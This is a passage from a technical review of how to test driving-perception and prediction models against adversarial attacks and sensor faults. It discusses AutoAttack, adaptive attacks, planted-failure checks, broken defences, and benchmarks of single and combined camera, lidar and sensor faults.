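3. FAB, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer instead of the highest loss within the budget. It also targets nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random changes, guided only by the network's output scores.

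The ensemble includes Square Attack because the other three attacks all depend on gradients and can fail on the same defence. One defence in Croce and Hein's tests had 79.28% accuracy on clean inputs. FAB did not lower its accuracy, the two versions of Auto-PGD lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. Testing with only the gradient-based attacks would have overstated the defence's robustness by at least 11.9 points. Square Attack was also the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST networks.

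This attack is usually weaker elsewhere. On most of the CIFAR-10 networks, it left accuracy several points higher than the gradient-based attacks did, and in its worst case it was 70 points behind the best attack. It is still useful because it fails for different reasons than the gradient-based attacks do.

AutoAttack's fixed settings make its results easy to compare across papers and stop developers from choosing weak settings. Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. They tuned and tested it on images, so a tester with sensor data should check whether each component makes sense for that data.

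### Counting the worst attack on each input

Robust accuracy covers every perturbation in the budget, so an input counts as a failure if any attack breaks it. Suppose the invented team attacks 1,000 inputs that its classifier gets right. PGD breaks 300 of them, and a gradient-free attack breaks 120, including 90 that PGD also breaks. Using PGD alone, the team would report a robust accuracy of 70%. But the two attacks together break 300 + 120 − 90 = 330 inputs, so robust accuracy on the 1,000 is at most 67%.

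With a clean accuracy of 96%, those 1,000 inputs would come from a test set of about 1,042. Robust accuracy on the full set is then at most 670 out of 1,042, or 64%.

The same rule applies to random starts and to attack examples stored from earlier versions. In the Croce and Hein example above, accuracy under the four attacks together was 18.50%, about two points lower than under Square Attack alone. Carlini and colleagues add that counting this way prevents a common confusion, in which model A looks better under one attack and model B under another.

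The 30 inputs that only the gradient-free attack broke are worth examining, because PGD uses more information and should have broken nearly all of them. If they share a trait, such as darkness or a saturated sensor, the team may have found a region where the gradient is useless.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

A standard attack can fail because the defence breaks an assumption the attack relies on. In an adaptive evaluation, the evaluator first works out why the defence would stop the attack, then changes the attack accordingly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduces general methods for the most common cases.

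Some defences process the input with an operation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding or a denoising filter. The tester runs the real operation when computing the output and replaces it with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. If the operation hardly changes its input, the approximation can be the identity, which passes the gradient through unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the real operation for the output is important. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation for both the output and the gradient, the attack became far less effective against one defence and useless against another.

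Other defences randomise the input or the network. A single gradient then reflects only one random draw, and a perturbation computed from it may fail on the next. The tester therefore averages the gradient over many draws to find a perturbation that works against most of them. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step when attacking randomised networks. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the random seed. If the attack still fails, it probably has a bug.

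A defence may also include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack on such a system has to change the classification without being rejected, so its loss needs a term for each goal. For a vehicle, the tester also has to decide how to score a rejection. If rejecting a frame makes the car brake, forcing a rejection may itself be a successful attack.

All of this assumes that the attacker knows the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who doesn't know it, and they regard withstanding that attacker as a bare minimum.

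### Checks that expose a weak attack

Larger budgets and more information should never make an attack weaker, and this gives testers several checks that need no knowledge of the true robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend these, among others:

| Check | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|
| Many-step attacks beat single-step ones | A bad step size, a bug or masked gradients |
| Success rises with ε | The attack overshoots or gets stuck |
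| Success reaches 100% when ε is very large | The attack isn't working |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | The attack stopped too early |
| Gradient-free and random attacks rarely win | Masked gradients |
| Attacks borrowed from another network rarely win | Masked gradients |

The large-ε check works because a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the input. On images with pixels from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues point to an early defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7, which is impossible against a competent attack. The original evaluation used only FGSM.

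For the invented detector, the team can raise ε until it is large enough to turn any obstacle reading into an ordinary empty-road reading. If the attack still fails on some obstacles, it is missing perturbations that would work.

The doubling check would have shown that 40 steps were too few in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST tests, where increasing the number to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The number of steps needed varies. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on ordinary photographs usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. Gradient-free attacks often need more than 100,000 queries per input, twenty times what AutoAttack allows. A gradient-free attack that finds few adversarial examples with a small query budget is therefore weak evidence that the gradients are sound.

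An attack can pass every check and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following it mindlessly.

### Planting a failure for the attack to find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a more direct test. They modify the classifier so that a failure certainly exists within the budget, then see whether the attack can find it. For each test input, the procedure is:

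1. Draw random points well inside the budget and label them, along with the clean input, as class 0. Draw other points on the edge of the budget and label them class 1.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to separate the two classes perfectly, and skip the input if that proves impossible.
3. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the clean input. Every class 1 point is a failure it could find.
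4. Try about as many random points as the attack used queries, to see how easy the failures are to find by luck.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of inputs and clearly beats the random search. Keeping most of the network also keeps whatever might be obstructing the gradients.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 of them failed. In one of these, the original attack found the planted failure for only 4% of inputs. The evaluation code had left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted failure, and the defence's accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

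Another defence used a detector, but its original evaluation used an attack that ignored the detector. An attack that took the detector into account reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two of the flawed evaluations passed the planted test. One used the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so the attack pushed the network towards the right answer on inputs it had already got wrong, which raised its accuracy. The planted test couldn't reveal this mistake because the modified network makes no clean errors. Testers can avoid the mistake by counting every clean error as a failure before the attack starts. In the other evaluation, random search found more than 75% of the planted failures, so the test was too easy to prove anything.

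The test also flagged four of the improved attacks that had since broken these defences. These attacks were strong enough to refute the published claims, but stronger ones probably exist. An attack that fails the test can therefore still find genuine counterexamples, but its results can't support a claim that no others exist.

The hypothetical team could run the test on its own detector in a few days. If FGSM misses most of the planted failures, the 91% FGSM result is very weak evidence of robustness.

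### How stronger attacks changed the record

Specialists distrust a high robust accuracy because earlier defences have failed against adaptive attacks. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Using attacks adapted to each of these seven, the researchers broke six completely and one partly, while staying within the original papers' threat models. The attacks reduced accuracy to 5% or less for five of the seven.

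Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions by a different route. Their main attack, SPSA, needs no gradients from the network. It compares the loss when a small random pattern is added to the input with the loss when the same pattern is subtracted. Averaging over many patterns gives an estimate of the best direction in which to change the input. Because SPSA measures how the loss changes over finite steps, it can work even when the exact gradient is misleading.

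These are some of the revisions, with different datasets and budgets from row to row:

| Defence | Published or original figure | After stronger attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which cleans up the image first | 75% | under 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
| A learned denoiser | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | under 1% | Uesato and colleagues |
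| The CIFAR-10 network with the largest fall | 66.9% | 26.9% | Croce and Hein |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47.0% | 44.0% | Croce and Hein |

Athalye and colleagues had also broken PixelDefend and the random-resizing defence, reducing their accuracy under attack to 9% and 0%. Two groups using different methods therefore found that these defences gave almost no protection.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, in the last row, is the exception: it withstood the attacks in all of these studies and lost only about three points. Strong attacks therefore don't break every defense, so whether a defense survives them is some evidence of how robust it is.

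By 2020 most developers knew that FGSM wasn't enough, but many evaluations were still too weak. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, and for 48 of them they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. In the same year, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The original evaluations of these defences had included adaptive attacks, but the attacks weren't adapted well enough to reveal the weaknesses.

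### Current practice

AutoAttack is now the usual robustness test for image classifiers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defences, and so does Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark of fast training methods. AttackBench compares implementations of gradient-based attacks, while AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can break published defences without human help. Adaptive attacks have been slow, specialised work, but capable agents could make them a routine part of testing.

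Driving research often lags behind. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) attacked an object detector on a small robot car with FGSM and ten-step PGD. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector found, was 0.68 on clean images. At ε = 0.04 it fell to 0.46 under FGSM and 0.15 under PGD. The detector is clearly not robust at that budget, but ten steps give no basis for treating 0.15 as the worst case. The budget is also slightly ambiguous, because the paper equates 0.04 with 8/255, which is about 0.03.

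### Sign recognition and distance estimation

In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues used a YOLOv8 object detector to detect stop signs, and OpenPilot's distance model. Attacks on the distance model could alter only the part of the image showing the car ahead. The error is the average difference between the distance estimates for the attacked and clean images.

| Perturbation | Error within 20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | Stop signs found (recall) |
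|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 m | 0.01 m | 0.03 m | 0.14 m | 63.1% |
| FGSM | 18.34 m | 4.25 m | 3.92 m | 4.65 m | 61.0% |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 m | 8.43 m | 8.11 m | 8.49 m | 89.3% |

The distance results follow the expected order, and Auto-PGD roughly doubles the FGSM error at every range. The errors are also positive, which is dangerous because the car ahead seems further away than it did before the attack, and a system that trusted the estimate would brake late. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors are probably largest at close range because the car ahead fills more of the image, which gives the attack more pixels to alter.

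The small errors under Gaussian noise are harder to interpret because the study appears to average signed errors (several of its other averages are negative), so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The average could be 0.01 m if all the estimates barely changed, but also if half were about 5 m too long and half about 5 m too short. The average absolute error would distinguish these two cases.

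The stop-sign results fail two of the checks above because Auto-PGD did less damage than a single step or random noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that Auto-PGD has limited effect on a detector with only one class. Auto-PGD may also have been a poor fit for the detector's loss, or its budget may have been smaller. The paper gives neither ε nor σ, so readers can't tell whether the three perturbations were similar in size. The 89.3% under Auto-PGD shouldn't count as evidence that the detector withstands strong attacks, since FGSM and noise made it miss more than a third of the signs.

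Chen and colleagues also tested defences. Randomly resizing and padding the image reduced the close-range error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 m to 5.04 m, and repairing the image with a diffusion model (an image generator) reduced it to 4.98 m. The paper describes applying these defences to attacked images, but doesn't describe an attack that takes the defence into account. Athalye and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues had broken the random-resizing method in 2018 with attacks designed to account for it. The defences may therefore protect against an attacker who doesn't know about them, but these results are little evidence that they would protect against one who does.

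Some defences had drawbacks even without a stronger attack. The diffusion model took one to two seconds per image, far too slow for driving. Training on a mixture of attacks reduced the close-range error under Auto-PGD to 5.84 m. However, under Gaussian noise alone, the retrained model underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 m away by an average of 43 m.

### Trajectory prediction on an Audi Q8

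*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) attacked models that predict the path a car will take through an intersection. The researchers ran three models on a moving Audi Q8 at three intersections in Ingolstadt. The models were a simple neural network, a transformer, and a network trained to imitate drivers using feedback from a critic network. Each model received 97 numbers describing the car's motion, the lane and up to ten nearby road users, and predicted 20 future positions.

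The models are regressors, which output quantities instead of classes, so robust accuracy does not apply. The main measure is the final displacement error, the distance between the last predicted position and the car's actual one. This error was under 10 cm on clean inputs. FGSM with ε = 0.05 added 1.8 to 2.9 m, and PGD with ten steps of 0.01 added 5.2 to 7.9 m. The PGD error was at least 1.8 times the FGSM error for every model at every intersection, and usually about three times.

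A tester who stopped at FGSM would have badly underestimated the possible error and could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model is best. Under PGD, the simple network did better than the transformer at two intersections and worse at the third. No model was consistently the most robust, even though their clean errors were nearly the same.

The size of the errors is less informative than it looks, because the attack applied ε = 0.05 to raw values in mixed units. That is 5 cm for a neighbouring car's position and almost 3 degrees for a heading. If the lane's curvature is in the usual unit of inverse metres, a change of 0.05 turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 m. A car that correctly followed this bend for 15 m would end up more than 5 m to the side. Some of the measured error could therefore be a sensible response to the altered curvature.

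The attack also altered the entries that mark whether a road user is present, which should be 0 or 1. Perturbing one feature group at a time, with a separate physical budget for each, would show how much of the error comes from changes a real sensor could produce. The paper lists attacks on separate groups as future work.

A smaller problem with the comparison is that the clean error for the same model at the same intersection differs between the FGSM and PGD results, which suggests that the two attacks ran on different samples. The differences are only a few centimetres, so they can't explain a gap of several metres, but they rule out scoring each input by its worst attack.

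Finally, the researchers ran the models open-loop, so the Audi never followed the predictions. The 7.9 m is an error in a predicted path, not the distance by which a car left its lane. Closed-loop tests would be needed to show whether the rest of the system would have caught the error.

### The dispute over white-box attacks

Most of the attacks in these studies assume an attacker who knows the model's parameters and can change its inputs directly. In *FEVA-ICS*, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues criticize this assumption as unrealistic because attackers rarely have such access to real industrial control systems. The Audi attack requires even more access, including control of the software between perception and planning. Someone with that control could delete a pedestrian from the list of road users without attacking the model. Carlini and colleagues defend white-box testing but acknowledge that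 real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

One reply is that keeping the parameters secret is poor protection. If they leak, a manufacturer can't replace the network in every car it has sold as quickly as it could change a password. OpenPilot's software is open source, so an attacker doesn't have to steal it. An attacker without the parameters can also train a similar network and transfer perturbations from it. When Mądry and colleagues did this to their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when the attack had direct access to the network. Perturbations from a copy with ordinary training lowered accuracy only to 86.0%.

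The other reply is that a deliberate search can find failures too rare for random testing, which is useful even when there is no attacker. If a strong search finds no failure within the perturbation budget, random disturbances of that size are unlikely to cause one either.

The argument is weaker when the search succeeds, because a successful attack shows that a failure exists but not how often it will occur. On the linear model, an attacker succeeds at ε = 0.1, but independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 almost never changes the model's prediction.

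How much the objection matters therefore depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a classifier is robust to every perturbation up to ε, one valid white-box counterexample refutes the claim for that input, even if no one could carry out the attack. If the claim is that the vehicle is secure, the objection is serious, and the tester should model what an attacker could plausibly reach, such as a sticker on a sign or a compromised data link. A failure under full access may exaggerate the risk from such attacks, and passing a test at a small ε doesn't show that the classifier can withstand a large, visible sticker.

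To test a claim that the system rarely fails in ordinary use, the tester should consider how likely the perturbation the attack found is to occur without an attacker. A perturbation that requires a hundred independent errors to coincide may never occur, but a warm sensor housing could lower all hundred readings together on any summer afternoon.

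## Testing realistic and combined faults

A system can pass a separate test for each disturbance and still fail when two occur together. On a summer afternoon, a warm sensor housing will probably coincide with other problems, such as sun shining into the camera or dust on the lidar.

Suppose the heat lowers all hundred of the linear model's readings by 0.06. The example obstacle's score falls from 1.0 to 0.4, and the model still detects the obstacle. An FGSM step with ε = 0.05 alone lowers the score to 0.5, and the model again detects it. Together, the drift and the attack lower every reading by 0.11, so the score falls to −0.1 and the model misses the obstacle.

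| Shared drift | Score | Score after FGSM, ε = 0.05 | Missed under fresh noise, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3 in 10 million |
| −0.06 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.3% |
| +0.06 | 1.6 | 1.1 | under 1 in 10¹⁵ |

Neither the negative drift nor ordinary noise does any real harm alone, but together they make the model miss the obstacle in 2.3% of frames. Positive drift protects the model, so a tester who tried only that direction would conclude that drift and noise together were safer than noise alone.

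On this model, the mixture is equivalent to a larger perturbation budget ε, but most mixtures have no such equivalent. For example, no value of ε describes a late camera frame combined with a stuck wheel-speed sensor.

### The main sensor faults

| Fault | Effect on the reading | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A fresh random error each time | Electronics in the image sensor |
| Bias | A constant offset | Poor calibration |
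| Drift | An offset that changes slowly | A sensor warming up |
| Scaling | The true value times a constant factor | Wrong amplifier gain |
| Spikes | Isolated readings that are far off | A loose connector |
| Saturation | Values beyond a limit become the limit | Sun in the camera |
| Stuck reading | The same value again and again | Frozen driver software |
| Missing data | No value, or a placeholder | Lost network packets |
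| Timing error | A correct value from the wrong moment | Clocks that disagree |
| Misalignment | A correct value in the wrong place | A bump that turns the lidar |

The invented team's noise test covers only the first row. Several other faults are harder to notice because the readings stay plausible. At 20 m/s, for example, a lidar frame that arrives 100 ms late looks normal but makes a stationary obstacle seem 2 m further away than it is.

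Testers should inject faults in raw units, before standardisation. Suppose a radar's average range reading is 40 m with a standard deviation of 20 m, and a gain error makes every reading 10% too short. An object at 40 m then appears at 36 m, and its standardised value changes from 0 to −0.2. If a test multiplies the standardised value by 0.9 instead, the value stays at 0, so the simulated fault has little or no effect on readings near the average.

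### Choosing faults for a particular vehicle

A hazard analysis gives the widest list of possible faults. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common form, engineers go through every component and write down how it could fail and what would follow. Tian, Ding and colleagues used this method in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) to derive 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. For instance, a lidar's enclosure can shift on a bumpy road, its emitter can lose beams with age, and its receiver can pick up pulses from other vehicles. The list can include faults that the fleet has never had, but engineers can't tell from it how common any of them are.

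Maintenance records give fault rates, but only for faults that somebody noticed. A tester can find some of the others by searching logs for values that repeat exactly, gaps in the timestamps, readings at the end of a sensor's range, and pairs of sensors that disagree for minutes at a time.

How long a fault lasts matters as much as how often it starts. Suppose a bump knocks a camera out of alignment once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the vehicle is driven for another 100 hours before a mechanic notices. Misalignment then affects 1% of driving time. A wheel-speed reading that sticks for ten seconds once every 1,000 hours affects only about 0.0003%, although it starts ten times as often.

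Fault severity should also come from the vehicle's own data where possible, because general figures vary too much to be useful. According to *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, the sensor biases compiled from the aerospace literature range from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value.

### Results for single faults

Two 2026 benchmarks show how much a robustness result depends on which faults the tester picks. Both inject one fault at a time and test models that predict quantities rather than classes, so their figures don't apply directly to an obstacle classifier.

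*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* introduces SensorFault-Bench, which tests forecasts of air quality in Beijing, the output of a wind turbine at Penmanshiel, the state of an electricity transformer, and traffic on California freeways. Its eight faults are a constant offset (called drift in the paper), reduced amplitude, noise, single spikes, stretched timing, compressed timing, stuck sensors and missing data. Severity varies at random from zero to a fixed maximum, such as noise of one standard deviation or a gap of half the input window. The benchmark measures a model's degradation as its error under the worst of the eight faults divided by its error on clean data.

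Training on PGD examples reduced degradation on the air-quality and wind-turbine data but increased it on the Traffic dataset. All three results held across random seeds. On the first two datasets, noise and other errors in the values did the most damage, and PGD training teaches a model to resist small changes in values. On Traffic, the worst faults were stuck sensors and missing data, and training on a separate set of simulated sensor faults reduced degradation.

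The Traffic result is less bad for PGD than it seems, because PGD training also lowered the models' absolute error on that dataset. A smaller clean error raises the ratio even if the error under faults stays the same, so a tester who reports only the ratio could reject a model that is more accurate both with and without faults.

The worst fault also depends on what the model has to predict. When the models forecast all seven channels of the transformer data six hours ahead, the worst fault for six of the seven models was stuck sensors or missing data. When they forecast only the oil temperature from the same inputs, the worst fault for every model was noise or reduced amplitude. A fault ranking from one component of a vehicle may therefore be wrong for another component that reads the same sensors.

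MuViS-C, from Brandt and colleagues, tests virtual sensors, which estimate something that is hard to measure directly, such as a tyre's temperature from the driver's inputs and the car's motion. It covers nine datasets and ten faults, each at 20 severities on one channel at a time. The model that degraded least changed with the fault:

| Fault | Model with the least degradation |
|---|---|
| Noise and spikes | XGBoost, a set of decision trees |
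| Scaling, constant or changing | Transformer trained with PGD |
| Saturation, hard or soft | Transformer trained with random channels missing |
| Bias, drift and stuck readings | Transformer pretrained to repair faulty channels |

A team that compared these models by adding Gaussian noise and called the noise "sensor drift" would have picked XGBoost, even though another model performed better under drift.

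Rankings also shifted between datasets. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had the lowest average error under faults when estimating heart rate and the highest when estimating tyre temperature. It was the most accurate model overall on clean data, but faults roughly doubled its error on average, while XGBoost's error rose by 28%. So it isn't safe to choose a model for a particular vehicle by its accuracy on clean data or its results on another dataset.

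### Trade-offs between perturbation types

The mixed results of PGD training fit those of *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), which proved that in a simple statistical setting, a classifier has to trade robustness to one type of perturbation against robustness to another. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it also found that networks trained against several attacks at once were less robust to each attack than networks trained against that attack alone.

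Two linear models show how such a trade-off can arise. The first is the model with 100 weights of 0.1, and the second has a weight of 1 on a single channel and 0 on the rest. Both give the example obstacle a score of 1.0, so the second model's channel must read 1.0.

| Test | 100 weights of 0.1 | One weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | misses 2.3% | misses 2.3% |
| Smallest ε at which FGSM succeeds | 0.1 | 1.0 |
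| Score with the second model's channel stuck at its average of 0 | 0.9 | 0, so it misses the obstacle |

The second model uses only one sensor, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the other 99 channels. It therefore withstands ten times the FGSM budget that the first model does, but it has no other input to use when that sensor sticks. The noise test gives identical results for the two models at every σ, so it can't help a team choose between them.

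This is a trade-off between two particular models, and a better design might beat both. But a team that trains its classifier against one kind of disturbance should rerun the tests for all the others, because some of those results may have got worse.

### Perturbing camera images

Testers have far more perturbations to choose from for camera images. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) found 38 types in the literature and compared 32 of them. They first removed perturbations that made the driving task meaningless, such as turning the image upside down. For each of the others, they raised the intensity until they could no longer understand the scene themselves, then set the maximum one step lower.

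They tested two networks. One labels every pixel of an image and is scored by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. The other steers a simulated car and controls its speed. It drove ten roads at five intensities in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car.

| Perturbation | Pixel-labelling score | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
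| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

Gaussian noise was one of the three most damaging perturbations for pixel labelling but one of the milder ones for driving. Snow hardly affected the labelling but made the simulated car leave the road in 35 of 50 runs in the Udacity simulator. Results also differed between the two simulators, which Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute to differences in how the simulators model the car's movement. The most damaging perturbations for one network or simulator are therefore a poor guide to which will be most damaging for another.

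The completion rates also understate the damage. On the roads that the car completed in Udacity under Gaussian noise, a measure of unsteady steering rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

### Camera and lidar faults together

Many vehicles combine cameras with lidar partly so that one can compensate if the other fails. In *MSC-Bench*, Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works using ten disturbances and six pairings of a camera fault with a lidar fault. One pairing combines a camera crash, in which two, four or five camera views go blank, with incomplete echo, in which the lidar loses readings at a rate of 75%, 85% or 95%. For each of six object detectors, the table gives the share of its clean detection score that it kept, averaged over the three severities.

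| Detector | Camera crash | Incomplete echo | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 72% | 74% | 59% |
| DeepInteraction | 62% | 60% | 46% |
| TransFusion | 72% | 54% | 52% |
| SparseFusion | 66% | 52% | 54% |
| BEVFusion | 64% | 45% | 45% |
| Is-Fusion | 69% | 63% | 52% |

Each fault alone lowered every detector's score by at least a quarter, so the table doesn't support Hao and colleagues' description of the separate effects as "minimal". The two faults together did cause substantial damage, as they report, but for all six detectors the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the two separate losses. For BEVFusion and SparseFusion, the combination was no worse than the lidar fault alone.

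Another odd BEVFusion result is that adding either of the two camera faults to any of the three lidar faults changed its score by no more than 0.01 percentage points. The detector may stop using its cameras once the lidar data is bad. The camera fault may also never have reached the detector in those runs, or the cameras may already have been off in the lidar-only runs. A tester who sees scores match this closely should inspect the injected images before interpreting the result.

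The same benchmark has a clearer example of one fault making another worse. GeMap, which builds road maps from camera and lidar data, kept 89% of its score when the lidar lost some of its beams, 46% after a camera crash, and 32% with both faults. Losing the beams therefore lowered the score by 11% when the cameras worked, but by 30% when they had already failed. A tester who saw only the 89% result might have dropped the lidar fault from the test plan as harmless.

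Losing a sensor completely can be much worse than degrading it. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) found that the detection accuracy of standard fusion models fell to zero without lidar, even though every camera still worked. Accuracy fell less when the cameras failed and the lidar worked. Their redesigned version, trained partly on inputs with one sensor missing, reached an accuracy of up to 34.7 out of 100 without lidar. Having two kinds of sensor therefore doesn't guarantee a fallback, so the test plan should include the total loss of each.

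### Injecting faults into a driving system

A lower detection score doesn't necessarily lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. Tian and colleagues built FADE to find faults that cause safety violations, and used it on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. FADE runs each simulated scenario with and without a fault. It counts a violation only if the fault-free run was safe and, in the faulty run, the car had a collision, obstructed another road user, broke a traffic rule or failed to reach its destination.

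FADE also uses a genetic algorithm to search for harmful versions of each fault. The algorithm starts with a few random settings, such as angles for a tilted lidar, and keeps those that bring the car closest to a collision or furthest from its fault-free path. It then combines and alters them to produce the next set. In the same scenarios, this search found more violations than random settings did.

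| Fault | Violations in 100 scenarios, camera | Violations in 100 scenarios, lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection (wrong angle) | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Displacement (wrong position) | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

These are averages over ten repetitions. Apollo coped with a misaligned camera but hardly ever with a misaligned lidar, which it relies on to locate obstacles. The most harmful camera fault was a broken lens, with 34.2 violations, while the mildest lidar fault caused 51. Tian and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the lidar points, which caused 41.1 violations, fewer than any of their eight lidar faults. They didn't match the severities, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that noise can substitute for the other faults.

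Other fusion systems have different weak points. In *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023), Gaussian noise did more harm when added to camera images than to lidar data.

Tian and colleagues combined faults only when they had a common cause, such as strong light that overexposes the camera and interferes with the lidar. They report that this pair greatly increased violations, because neither sensor could compensate for the other. Combining deflection with displacement gave 95.9 violations, hardly more than lidar deflection alone. But the maximum was 100, which left almost no room for an increase, so a tester looking for interactions should use milder faults.

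They then recreated some of the violations with a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes as the other road users. With a bright torch shining on both sensors, 92% of the simulated violations also happened on the road, compared with 82% for lidar deflection and 60% for a partly covered lens. These figures are good evidence that the simulated faults resemble real ones, although two in five of the lens violations might not happen outside the simulator. The violation counts don't estimate how often Apollo would fail in traffic, because FADE selected the fault settings to cause violations.

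### Designing the mixtures

When several faults affect one sensor, the order in which the code applies them matters. Suppose a sensor can't report values above 1.0, the true reading is 0.9 and the drift is +0.3. Adding the drift and then applying the limit gives 1.0. Applying the limit first gives 1.2, a value that the sensor can't produce. The code should follow the path of the signal:

```
x = misalign(scene)                      # mounting
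x = gain * x + bias + drift + noise      # sensing element
x = round_to_steps(clip(x, low, high))   # saturation and rounding
x = deliver(x)                           # delays, gaps, stuck readings
x = attack(x)                            # wherever the attacker has access
```

The attack should compute its gradient on the drifted input, not the clean one. This makes no difference for the linear model, but in a network the drift may have changed which directions are harmful. If the attacker can only change the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, the attack should be applied before the sensor drift.

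The tests can then go from simple to complex:

1. **Single faults.** Test each fault at several severities and in both directions, and note where failures begin.
2. **Pairs.** Combine faults at severities that the system mostly withstands separately.
3. **Combinations weighted by frequency.** Estimate how often the system would fail in use, given how often each combination occurs.
4. **The worst combination.** Search for it separately, within limits on the severity and number of faults.

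When testing a pair of faults, the tester should compare results input by input. Suppose the example team's classifier gets 9,600 inputs right when there are no faults. One fault makes it misclassify 200 of them and another 300, with 100 in common, so 400 fail under at least one of the faults alone. If the classifier misclassifies 1,100 when both faults are present, at least 700 of those inputs fail only under the combination, and single-fault tests can't find them.

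The third step needs separate samples for rare conditions. Suppose the linear model always has fresh noise of σ = 0.2, and the shared drift of −0.06 is present for 2% of driving time. The model misses the example obstacle in 2.3% of frames with drift, and nearly all misses occur during drift, so the overall miss rate is 2% of 2.3%, or about 1 frame in 2,200. A random sample of 10,000 frames would contain only about 200 with drift and about five misses. Testing 10,000 frames with drift would give about 230 misses, so it's better to measure the miss rate on those frames and then multiply it by 2%.

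A weighted average can hide a rare but disastrous combination of faults, so the worst-case search is separate. This search could be genetic, like FADE's. The report should also list the two results separately.

### The cost of testing every combination

Testing a full grid of settings is practical for single faults but quickly becomes impractical for combinations of faults. One of the motor-racing datasets in MuViS-C has 22 channels, so applying ten faults at 20 severities to each channel gives 4,400 settings. With 21,357 test inputs, that is about 94 million predictions per model. Testing every pair of these settings on two different channels would take about 200 billion predictions.

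Driving simulations are much slower. Suppose the team has 100 one-minute scenarios and ten faults, each at three severities. On one simulator running in real time, testing the faults one at a time takes 50 hours, and testing all the pairs takes 28 days. Testing every combination of the ten faults would take about 200 years.

*Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* describes an algorithm that uses overlap scores between disturbances to filter out similar ones, leaving fewer to test. Software testers often use a pairwise design, which covers every pair of settings in as few tests as possible, a few dozen in this case. But most of those tests would contain seven or eight faults at once, which is very unrealistic and would make it impossible to tell from a failure which pair had caused it. It seems better here to test fewer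 pairs and leave everything else clean.

A tester who checks only the mildest and most severe levels of a fault could miss a failure in between. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) raised the intensity of simulated weather step by step until an object detector first failed. A binary search would need fewer steps, but it assumes that a detector that fails at one intensity also fails at every higher one. They point out that nobody knows whether this is true of object detectors.

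### Dependence between faults

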